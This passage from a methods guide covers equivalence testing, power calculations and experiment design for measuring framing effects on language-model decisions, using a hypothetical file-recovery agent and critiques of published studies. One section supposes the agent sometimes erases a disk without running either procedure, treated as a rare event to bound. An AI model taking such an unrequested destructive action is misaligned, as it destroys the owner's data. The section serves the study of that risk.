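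The researchers applied scenario-level sign-flip tests only to the scores from 1 to 5. The average risk rating was 0.285 points higher under the loss frame (*p* = 0.0003 after correction for testing three scores). Human raters who didn't know the frame also rated the replies to loss texts as presenting more risk (3.51 compared with 3.24). The researchers could easily have tested the recommendations the same way, for example by counting "yes" as 1, "uncertain" as 0 and "no" as −1.

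The frame's effect on the risk rating was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 points when it was 80%. If two experiments had each tested only one of these probabilities, one could have found an effect about five times as large as the other.

Since the main experiment had no repeats, the researchers ran a smaller one with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 32 of the scenarios, rewrote each in a conversational style and ran every prompt three times. Two runs with the same frame gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time (interval 5.6% to 8.7%), compared with 34.3% for two runs with different frames (31.5% to 37.1%). Noise explains only a small part of the disagreement in these three models. The other four were not retested, so we can't tell how much of Qwen's 21.6%, for example, is noise.

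The conversational versions changed recommendations about as often as the original templates did on the same scenarios (34.2% and 36.8%). This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the originals' stiff style, but it doesn't rule out a wording effect. Each rewrite left a slot for the probability, which the researchers filled with a gain sentence or a loss sentence. The rewrites changed only the text around that sentence, so the word "not" and the different number could still be responsible. In terms of the equation, the main experiment has 240 draws of *v_s* but only one template for each frame.

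The researchers also tried two ways to reduce the effect. The first was to state both probabilities in every prompt. This made the gain and loss versions identical, so recommendations changed only 6.7% of the time, about as often as in repeated runs of one frame. The method is practical for anyone who can rewrite prompts before a model reads them, but it removes the frames instead of making the model less sensitive to them. The second method kept the two texts different and told the model to work out both probabilities before giving advice. Recommendations still changed 22.8% of the time.

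## Showing that decisions do not change

Suppose the file-recovery agent chooses the certain procedure in 30 of 40 runs under the gain frame and 24 of 40 under the loss frame. The difference of 15 percentage points is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.15 on a standard test). This does not show that the frame has no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 35 points and so includes very large effects.

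A non-significant result can mean that the experiment was too small. If the agent's true choice rates were 75% and 65%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about five times in six. An experimenter who wanted to report invariance could therefore get a non-significant result just by stopping early. Very large experiments, on the other hand, can find significant differences that few owners would care about, such as the difference between 71% and 69.5% with 20,000 runs per frame.

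*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows that finding no significant difference between prompts does not establish that accuracy stayed the same. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from law school admission tests under three prompts: a plain question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and a demand for the answer letter alone. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Ku then tested whether the differences were smaller than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons, but the two smallest models passed none. One of these small models scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, which looks stable, but its answers varied too much to rule out a 2-point difference. GPT-5 had an easier test because accuracy near 99% leaves little room for variation.

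### Two one-sided tests

To show invariance, the experimenter first chooses an equivalence margin Δ, the largest difference in choice rate that will count as no difference. Let *D* be the true difference between the frames. The standard method, called two one-sided tests or TOST, tries to reject two hypotheses:

D ≤ −Δ and D ≥ Δ

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the experimenter concludes that *D* lies between −Δ and Δ. With an estimated difference *d* and a standard error *SE*, this requires

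(d + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (Δ − d) / SE > 1.645

A simpler way to state the same rule is that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, must lie entirely inside the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that this is a 90% interval even though the tests use the 5% level. This is because the interval leaves out 5% at each end, and each test concerns only one end.

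Running two tests doesn't require a correction for multiple testing, because each test has to reject its null hypothesis. If the true difference is outside the margin, one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

Now suppose the file-recovery agent takes the certain procedure in 284 of 400 runs under the gain frame (71%) and 276 of 400 under the loss frame (69%). The difference is 2 points and its standard error is

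√(0.71 × 0.29 / 400 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 400) = 0.032

An ordinary test gives a *p*-value of about 0.54. The 90% interval runs from about −3.3 to 7.3 points.

| Margin | *p* for D ≤ −Δ | *p* for D ≥ Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0001 | 0.007 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 5 points | 0.015 | 0.18 | Equivalence not shown |

Failing to show that the difference is smaller than 5 points doesn't show that the frame matters. The results are consistent with a true difference of either zero or 7 points.

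This calculation also assumes that only the ten texts in the grid are of interest. If different wordings typically shift the choice rate by 6 points and the two frames have five unrelated wordings each, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.0 points. The 90% interval then runs from about −6.2 to 10.2 points, so the data no longer support equivalence even within 10 points.

### Justifying the margin

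The result can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs. Five pairs were equivalent within 0.02 on its error measure, and all ten were equivalent within 0.03. Someone who chose the margin after seeing those results could have reported either five or ten equivalent pairs, so the experimenter needs to choose and justify the margin before collecting data.

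The best basis for choosing a margin is usually the cost of a wrong decision. For example, suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 failed disks a year. The company prefers the procedure with a certain outcome, and each time the agent gambles instead, the extra work costs $50. If the company will tolerate $2,500 a year in losses caused by wording, the margin is 2,500 / (50 × 1,000), or 5 percentage points. Without a calculation like this, readers can't tell what a result means. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 points for differences in success rate, with no cost-based reason on record. In one comparison the estimated difference was exactly −10 points, and the records don't show whether a loss of that size would have mattered.

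The margin can also be based on how much human judgments vary. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. For the file-recovery agent, the experimenter could measure how much people's choices vary when they answer the same question twice. The human framing effect would be a poor margin because it averaged 22 points in the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites, so an agent could pass with an effect nearly as large as people's.

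Another option is to compare the margin with a change that everyone agrees is meaningful. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin because its better and worse groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for 3 and 7 points. In the file-recovery test, the text with reversed stakes produces such a change. If it moves the choice rate by 80 points, a 5-point margin is a sixteenth of that. But a small fraction of a large change can still have serious consequences, so this comparison works best alongside an estimate of those consequences.

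A margin in percentage points can be too wide when one option is rare. If an agent gambles in 1% of runs under one frame and 5% under the other, the 4-point difference is within a 5-point margin, but the agent gambles five times as often. For rare and harmful choices, the experimenter should set a smaller margin or limit the ratio of the two rates.

### Reporting the smallest supported margin

Instead of testing one margin, the experimenter can report the smallest margin that the data support:

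smallest margin = |d| + 1.645 × SE

In the worked case, this is 2 + 5.3 = 7.3 points. Readers with their own view of how large a change matters can compare it with this figure.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this approach to test whether models can report that someone has altered their internal computation. It measured how often a model's report ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, which would be 50% by guessing. Over 11,216 paired trials, the pooled result was about 50.07%, and the data ruled out a departure from chance of 0.15 percentage points or more. Ferrara argues that this means the researcher does not choose the margin.

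The bound applies only to the measure tested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, so its answers were exactly at chance, but its confidence in those answers ranked altered and unaltered runs correctly 64.7% of the time. Similarly, the model Jev's probabilities shifted between frames, while its choices barely changed.

Ruling out effects larger than some margin doesn't by itself show that decisions are invariant, because the smaller effects that remain may not be negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" for this reason. If the bound is wider than any margin someone could defend as negligible, the result is inconclusive.

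This way of reporting also makes better use of published non-significant results. Yorke found that presenting the judge's task as coding assistance did not reverse its verdicts significantly more often than rerunning the original instructions. The estimated excess was 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 2.05). The interval supports the more informative conclusion that the framing added at most about 2 percentage points to the reversal rate.

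### Rewording clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must either continue intensive care for a premature newborn or switch to comfort care. To check that the models' choices didn't depend on wording, the researchers reworded phrases that express a value, such as a patient's wishes, changing between 20% and 100% of the words in a phrase and leaving the rest of the case alone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every version ten times at temperature 1.

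The researchers defined the flip rate as the share of runs that departed from the majority choice in ten runs on the original text. This differs from the share of pairs that disagree. The average flip rate was 3% on the original text and below 9% at all five levels of rewording. The difference was not significant under a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers (*p* = 0.58).

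That *p*-value doesn't show that the flip rates are the same, and the averages are consistent with rewording having nearly tripled them. Comparing ranks is also a weak way to detect this kind of change. Models were nearly unanimous on most cases, so most flip rates are close to zero with or without rewording. If rewording completely reversed the choice in 5% of cases, the average flip rate would rise by about 5 percentage points, but the ranks would barely change.

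The flip rate rose slightly as more words changed (a correlation of 0.046, *p* = 0.002), which suggests a small effect of wording. But this test seems to treat about 4,700 reworded versions of only 50 cases as independent.

The 3% baseline is probably too low, because the researchers calculated it from the same runs that determined the majority. Suppose a model picks one recommendation 70% of the time regardless of wording. Ten runs will differ from their own majority about 26% of the time on average, while ten new runs will differ from that majority about 32% of the time. Rewording would then appear to add 6 percentage points of flips even though it had no effect. The bias almost disappears when a model is nearly unanimous. Calculating the baseline from a second batch of runs on the original text would remove it entirely.

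As a control, the researchers also reversed a value, for example by changing a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B. The flip rate rose to 23%, which shows that the models used the phrases and that the experiment could detect a change in their decisions.

But a control with a large effect can't show that the experiment would detect a small one. Reversal also changed the models' choices in only 23% of runs, 20 points above the 3% baseline, perhaps because each reversal changed only one of several values in a case. Rewording could have added up to 6 points, so its effect may have been sizable by comparison.

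An equivalence test would need a margin chosen in advance, perhaps 5 points of additional flips, and a separate batch of baseline runs. The researchers would then average the additional flips within each case, giving the analysis 50 observations instead of thousands. If the average were 4 points with a standard deviation of 15 between cases, the 90% interval would run from about 0.4 to 7.6. That would support equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. They would also need to check individual cases, because a rewording that makes a model's answers agree more across runs lowers the flip rate and can offset an increase in other cases when the results are averaged.

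### Equivalence from three runs

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested for equivalence. They gave language models puzzles that require putting a list in order by swapping neighboring items, and compared an ordinary prompt with one that encouraged longer reasoning. The second prompt raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across 12 models. They reported equivalence within 5 points for the four models with published test results.

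Each run covered 5,000 puzzles, but the tests used only the three average scores per prompt. With three runs, the 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.645. Even so, GPT-4o's reported *p*-value of 0.38 implies an interval from about −1.3 to 2.9 points, well inside the margin.

The interval is narrow because it measures how much the score changes when someone repeats the same puzzles. It should measure how much the effect of the prompt varies from puzzle to puzzle. The temperature was 0, so the three runs differed only through small irregularities in the servers and hardware. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs aren't independent samples and call the equivalence result "suggestive".

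A record of each puzzle's result under both prompts would have allowed a better test with the same data. Suppose that, of 5,000 puzzles, a model solves 300 only with the ordinary prompt and 340 only with encouragement. The difference is 40 puzzles, or 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of √640 / 5,000, or about 0.5 points. The 90% interval runs from about 0 to 1.6 points and reflects the variation between puzzles.

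The 5-point margin is also too wide to confirm Guo and colleagues' prediction that encouragement would add less than 2 points. Equivalence within 5 points does count against the rival explanation, which implied a gain of more than 10.

### Opposite shifts behind an average

A frame can push choices in different directions in different scenarios. The 34-point rise in the probability that Jev gave to the risky option came from the original disease problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports an 11-point fall for an adapted version. A personality assigned in the prompt can also reverse a framing effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), one such personality made gpt-oss-120B prefer the gamble under the gain frame.

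Adding scenarios can make this problem harder to see. Suppose the loss frame lowers the choice rate by 15 points in 40 scenarios and raises it by 15 points in another 40. The average difference is zero, and its 90% interval runs from about −2.8 to 2.8 points. The agent passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, although the frame changes its choice rate by 15 points in every scenario.

To detect this, the experimenter calculates the difference between frames in each scenario, then the standard deviation of those differences. As in the sign-flip test, a computer compares this standard deviation with values from shuffled data. Here, it shuffles the data by randomly swapping the frame labels within each matched pair of wordings. If the observed standard deviation is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the frame's effect probably varies between scenarios.

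Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, combined a test of this kind with an equivalence test. In 1,049 negotiations, one agent asked another, which held $100, for money on behalf of either one person or a group. The appeals name different beneficiaries, so this isn't strictly an invariance test, but the methods are the same. The researchers first confirmed that the framing changed what requesters wrote. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of messages under the individual framing and 44% under the group framing.

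Requesters obtained 19.8% of the money under the individual framing and 22.0% under the group framing. The two amounts were equivalent within 0.2 standard deviations but not within 0.15. Here, 0.2 standard deviations is about $6.50, nearly a third of the average amount transferred, so a margin that sounds small in standard deviations can be large in practice.

Sadab and colleagues then checked whether the framing helped some requesters and hurt others. The spread of its effects across the 15 requesters was $7.75, compared with $7.68 when they shuffled the labels (*p* = 0.47). This result is also non-significant, so it doesn't rule out moderate variation. If the spread is a standard deviation, real differences of $4 between requesters would have raised the expected spread only to about $8.70.

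To claim invariance in every scenario, an experimenter has to show that each scenario's interval fits inside the margin. A weaker claim, about most scenarios, can be based on the average effect and how much the true effects vary across scenarios. If the average effect is zero and the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, about 95% of scenarios shift by less than 8 points.

Framing effects can also vary within a single run. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes a trading agent that received six requests to join questionable trades. At the first two requests reported, it agreed 75% and 80% of the time under loss framings, and 45% and 40% under gain framings. The gap shrank by about 6 points with each later request, so an experimenter who recorded only the last decision might have found almost no effect. Because the requests always came in the same order, it is unclear from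 the data whether the framing wore off or the later requests were harder to accept.

### Preregistration and many tests

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For an equivalence test, the plan should name the scenarios, wordings, main measure, temperature, margin and method of analysis. It should also state how the experimenter will treat refusals and when data collection will stop. Otherwise, an experimenter whose interval ends at 7.3 points could set the margin at 8 after seeing the result, or keep adding runs until the interval happens to fall within the margin.

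Testing many frames and models also makes false positives more likely. Five frame comparisons on each of four models make 20 tests. If no frame had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. In a smaller set of 77 questions, Ku found a significant effect of the prompt on one of the eight models, whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 70% (*p* = 0.010). The effect disappeared in the larger set.

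Holm's correction limits such false alarms. The experimenter sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. With eight tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.00625, so Ku's result of 0.010 would not have passed. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the correction reduced the number of tasks with a significant effect of prompt style from three out of five to two.

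This correction makes differences harder to find, so it can't strengthen a claim of invariance. Guo and colleagues applied it across 173 combinations of model, task and prompt, and report that the effect of encouraging longer reasoning was still not significant. But a result that isn't significant before the correction can't become significant after it.

Equivalence tests need their own correction if the experimenter will report whichever ones pass. With 20 tests, the simplest method is to run each at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which replaces 1.645 with 2.81 in the formula for the interval. In the worked case, the smallest margin the result supports then grows from 7.3 to 11.1 points, so it no longer passes at a margin of 10. If the experimenter claims only that all 20 comparisons are equivalent, no correction is needed, because every test has to pass. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing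 and the tests are independent, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time.

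## Choosing the number of scenarios, wordings and runs

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. In the simplest case, the file-recovery agent reads one fixed text per frame, and the result only has to hold for those two texts. Run-to-run noise is then the only source of error.

### Detecting a difference between two texts

Suppose the agent's true choice rates are 80% under the gain text and 70% under the loss text. With *n* runs per frame, the standard error of the estimated difference is

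SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

An ordinary test at the 5% level reports a significant difference if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true difference *D* from one experiment to the next. For 80% of them to pass that threshold, *D* has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, which means D = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Solving for *n* gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / D²

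Telling a rate of 80% from one of 70% takes 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or 291 runs per frame. This gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Smaller effects need many more runs. Telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,248 per frame.

Many studies collect only a few answers per condition. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulated experiments on how many brands a model names when asked for recommendations. With five answers per condition, a test detected a conventionally "large" effect only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers per condition.

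"Large" here means a Cliff's δ of 0.474. Cliff's δ is the chance that a random result from one condition exceeds a random result from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. For a choice between two options, it equals p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁), which simplifies to p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two choice rates. A large effect is therefore a difference of about 47 percentage points. If the file-recovery agent's rate fell from 74% to 26%, an exact test on five runs per frame would detect the change only about 22% of the time.

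An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but they rested on synthetic data, and the corrected version withdraws them. It recommends a pilot instead, followed by

runs per prompt = 4 × variance between runs / variance between prompts

One target is to run each prompt enough times that 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences between the prompts. For 250 different questions, one or two runs of each were enough. For five versions of a single question, five runs of each gave a share of only 27%, with an interval from 0% to 52%. The 27% estimate would imply that about 54 runs are needed to reach 80%, but the interval is too wide to settle on any number. Framing tests resemble the single-question case because they compare versions of one decision.

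### Showing equivalence between two texts

An equivalence test succeeds if the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies inside the margin Δ. The estimate *d* must therefore fall within Δ − 1.645 × SE of zero. If the true difference is zero, the estimate can miss this range on either side. For 80% power, the experimenter can allow a 10% chance of a miss on each side, and 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.282 standard deviations above its mean. This gives Δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE, and so

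n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

If the true rate is 70% under both frames, the experiment needs 360 runs per frame for a margin of 10 percentage points and 1,439 per frame for a margin of 5.

The value 1.282 is the normal quantile at 1 − β/2, where β is the chance of failing to show equivalence, here 20%. It is easy to use 0.842, the quantile at 1 − β, by mistake. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses it to calculate how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers to save memory) is as accurate as the original. The formula assumes a true difference of zero and is meant to give 80% power, but 0.842 leaves a 20% chance of failing to show equivalence on each side, so the actual power is about 60%.

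All the question counts in Singh's tables should be about 39% higher. For MMLU with a 2-point margin, the typical requirement rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. In the file-recovery test, the same mistake would give 260 runs per frame instead of 360. Singh's argument that published claims of equivalence need a stated margin doesn't depend on these numbers.

The quantile at 1 − β is right when the true difference, D, is clearly closer to one edge of the margin, because nearly all the misses happen on that side. But the distance to that edge is shorter, so Δ − |D| replaces Δ in the formula. The table shows how this changes the number of runs per frame for choice rates centered on 70%.

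| True difference | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 360 | 1,439 |
| 2 points | 424 | 2,884 |
| 5 points | 1,036 | No number is enough |

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe an earlier study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two training runs each. The score measured how well the models told familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. With only two runs per method, the study had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, so its failure to show it provided little information about the methods.

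If the two methods were exactly equal, 12 runs of each would give 80% power to show that they differ by less than the margin of 0.01. If the true difference is the observed 0.0056, it is only 0.0044 from the edge of the margin. The power of 12 runs then falls to 36%, and reaching 80% takes about 42 runs per method. An experimenter who expects a small framing effect should include it when calculating the number of runs, since assuming zero always gives the smallest number.

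### Dividing runs between scenarios and wordings

A claim about more than two texts has more sources of error. Suppose the experiment has *S* scenarios, *W* wordings of each frame in each scenario, and *R* runs of each wording. Let σ_S be the standard deviation of the framing effect between scenarios and σ_W the standard deviation of the choice rate between wordings of one frame. The variance of the average framing effect is then

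Var = σ_S²/S + 2σ_W²/(SW) + 2p(1 − p)/(SWR)

The second and third terms contain a 2 because each frame has its own wordings and runs. More runs reduce only the third term, more wordings reduce the second and third, and more scenarios reduce all three.

If the framing effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, four scenarios give a standard error of at least 15/√4 = 7.5 points, however many runs the experimenter makes. The 90% confidence interval then extends more than 12 points on either side of the estimate, so the experiment can't show equivalence within 10 points. With 40 scenarios, the minimum standard error falls to about 2.4 points.

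The next table compares ways of using 2,000 runs per frame, assuming a choice rate near 70%, a σ_S of 15 points and a σ_W of 6 points.

| Scenarios | Wordings per frame | Runs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 points |

If the claim concerns only the file-recovery scenario, the first term disappears, but variation between wordings still limits precision. Showing equivalence within 10 points at 80% power requires a standard error of at most 10/2.93, or 3.4 points. With five unrelated wordings per frame, the standard error is at least 6 × √(2/5), or 3.8 points, however many runs are added. Ten wordings per frame require 94 runs per wording, and 20 require about 26. Matching the gain and loss wordings, as the file-recovery grid does, should lower these numbers, but a pilot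 is needed to find out by how much.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the same point about tests that compare the accuracy of two models. The formula there for the number of questions is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

With 5% significance and 80% power, the first bracket is again 1.96 + 0.84. δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The other two terms are the noise in each model's answers, divided by the number of answers *K* per question. Once these terms are much smaller than ω², more answers per question hardly help.

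In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use an ω² of 1/9, but the stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. With that value, the difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and even unlimited answers couldn't bring it below 5.7.

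Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 turns each chance into either 0 or 1. Repeated answers to the same question stop varying, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Low temperatures can likewise make framing effects vary more between scenarios.

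At the extreme, the experimenter could use a new scenario for every pair of runs, with one run per frame. If the frame has no average effect, the variance of each difference equals the flip rate between frames, so the flip rate replaces 2p(1 − p) in the equivalence formula. At a flip rate of 12%, the experiment needs 103 scenarios for a margin of 10 points. But with only one run per text, the experimenter can't measure the retest baseline or tell which scenarios have a framing effect, so at least two runs per text are better.

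### Four topics and 11,519 runs

Chandramouli and Gernand analyzed 11,519 runs, but their experiment was built on only four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Two described gains and two described losses, so they added a version of each in the opposite frame. They ran each text 30 times for every model and every limit on the number of information cards.

Their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in applying the results to new scenarios, but the counts they published for runs with cards can be used to estimate it. The table gives the framing effect for each topic in percentage points, almost always from 90 runs per frame. The first standard error treats the four topics as the only ones of interest, and the second treats them as a sample of possible topics.

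| Model | Outbreak | Fund | Storm | Wildfire | Average | SE, these topics | SE, topics in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 2 | 19 | 4 | 11 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 12 | 47 | 31 | 35 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 79 | 40 | 42 | 54 | 2.6 | 8.9 |

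The second standard error is between two and six times the first. The second is only a rough figure, because it comes from four values and the researchers wrote the topics rather than drawing them from a larger set. Each topic also has only one text per frame, so part of the variation may come from the wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the effect came from the outbreak topic, which resembles the well-known disease problem and was the only one to mention deaths.

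Ten times as many runs on the same four topics would lower Llama 4 Maverick's second standard error only from 8.5 to about 8.2 points. Spreading the original number of runs over 40 topics would lower it to about 3.5 points, if the effects varied as much across the new topics as across these four.

Averaging over so few topics can also hide a large effect in one of them. With four cards, GPT-4.1 met the researchers' criterion of a gap within 10 points. It chose the certain option in all 120 gain-frame runs and in 115 of the 120 loss-frame runs. The published results imply that at least four of the five loss-frame runs in which it gambled were among the 30 on the outbreak topic, so the estimated effect for that topic alone was at least 13 points.

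### Choices that rarely occur

Suppose the file-recovery agent sometimes erases the disk without running either procedure. If this happens with probability *p* in each run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that is still compatible with no occurrences, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

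After 100 runs without an erased disk, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a company that handles 1,000 failed disks a year would end up with about 30 erased disks. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the experimenter needs 2,995 runs without an erased disk.

Comparing two rare rates takes even more. The detection formula gives these numbers for 80% power.

| Rate under one frame | Rate under the other | Runs per frame |
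|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 282 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,507 |

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a normal distribution, which fits rare events poorly. Even so, an experiment large enough to compare the two procedures may be far too small to detect a doubling in the rate of erased disks.

The 3/n bound also applies only to the texts in the experiment. If one wording in 50 always makes the agent erase the disk, a random sample of five wordings will include no such wording about 90% of the time, even if each is run thousands of times. A sample of 100 wordings, each run once, would miss the behavior only 13% of the time. A search for rare behavior therefore benefits more from additional texts than from repeated runs.

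### A pilot and a main experiment for the file-recovery agent

The experimenter now wants to show that the frame changes the agent's average choice rate by less than 10 percentage points across recovery decisions of this kind, not just for the original disk. The new scenarios vary the number of files, the odds and the type of device. Suppose one run costs $0.10 and each new scenario costs $80, mostly to pay people to write and check its wordings.

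These prices determine how many runs to make per scenario. Let A = σ_S² + 2σ_W²/W, which is the part of the variance that more runs can't reduce, and B = 2p(1 − p). If *c_S* is the cost of a scenario and *c_R* the cost of a run, a given budget produces the smallest standard error when the number of runs per scenario and frame is

m = √(c_S × B / (2 × c_R × A))

With five wordings per frame and the earlier guesses of 15 and 6 points, *A* is about 0.024 and *B* is 0.42, so *m* is about 84. The experimenter rounds this to 80, or 16 runs per wording, half with each order of the options. If a run cost $2 instead, *m* would be about 19. When runs are expensive, it is worth writing more scenarios and running each one less often.

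After writing the scenarios and freezing the texts, the experimenter draws ten scenarios at random for a pilot. The pilot, like the retest baseline, has to use scenarios from the same set as the main comparison. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) judged the size of its main experiment by resampling data from an earlier experiment with different prompt wording, and did not directly test whether the noise was the same in both.

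The pilot has 10 × 2 × 80 = 1,600 runs and costs $960, including the scenarios. For each scenario, the experimenter calculates the difference in choice rate between the frames. Suppose these ten differences have a standard deviation of 17 points. That figure already includes the variation from scenarios, wordings and runs, so the experimenter can put it straight into the equivalence formula, with scenarios as the units:

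S = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 17² / 10² ≈ 25

The correction for estimating the standard deviation from so few scenarios raises this to about 27.

But ten scenarios give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and if the estimate happens to be low, the main experiment will be too small. Knopov and Shvai measured this risk with 1,000 copies of one image classifier, each trained from a different random seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per group, used it to set the size of a new experiment, and tested whether that experiment showed equivalence. They aimed for 80% of the experiments to show it, but only 66% did at one margin and 60% at a tighter one. When they used the upper 80% confidence limit of the pilot's variance instead, the rates rose to 80% and 78%, but the experiments needed about 50% more runs on average, including the pilot.

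For ten scenarios, the upper 80% limit on the standard deviation is 1.29 times the estimate, or 22 points. At that limit, the main experiment needs about 44 scenarios. It should leave out the pilot data, as Knopov and Shvai recommend for the simplest design, because reusing data that determined the sample size can change the false-positive rate.

| Claim | Scenarios (pilot + main) | Total runs | Total cost |
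|---|---|---|---|
| The ten existing texts, within 10 points | 1 | 720 | $72 |
| Recovery decisions of this kind, within 10 points | 10 + 44 | 8,640 | $5,184 |
| Recovery decisions of this kind, within 5 points | 10 + 168 | 28,480 | $17,088 |

The first row needs no pilot, because its claim covers only one scenario and texts that already exist. Each of the ten texts comes with its options in two orders, and running each version 36 times gives 360 runs per frame.

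If the pilot's estimate of 17 points is accurate, the experiment with 44 scenarios has about a 97% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points when the frame has no average effect. If the true average effect is 5 points, the chance falls to about 61%. An experimenter who can't afford this design should narrow the claim rather than widen the margin, for example by limiting it to one type of device whose scenarios resemble each other more closely.
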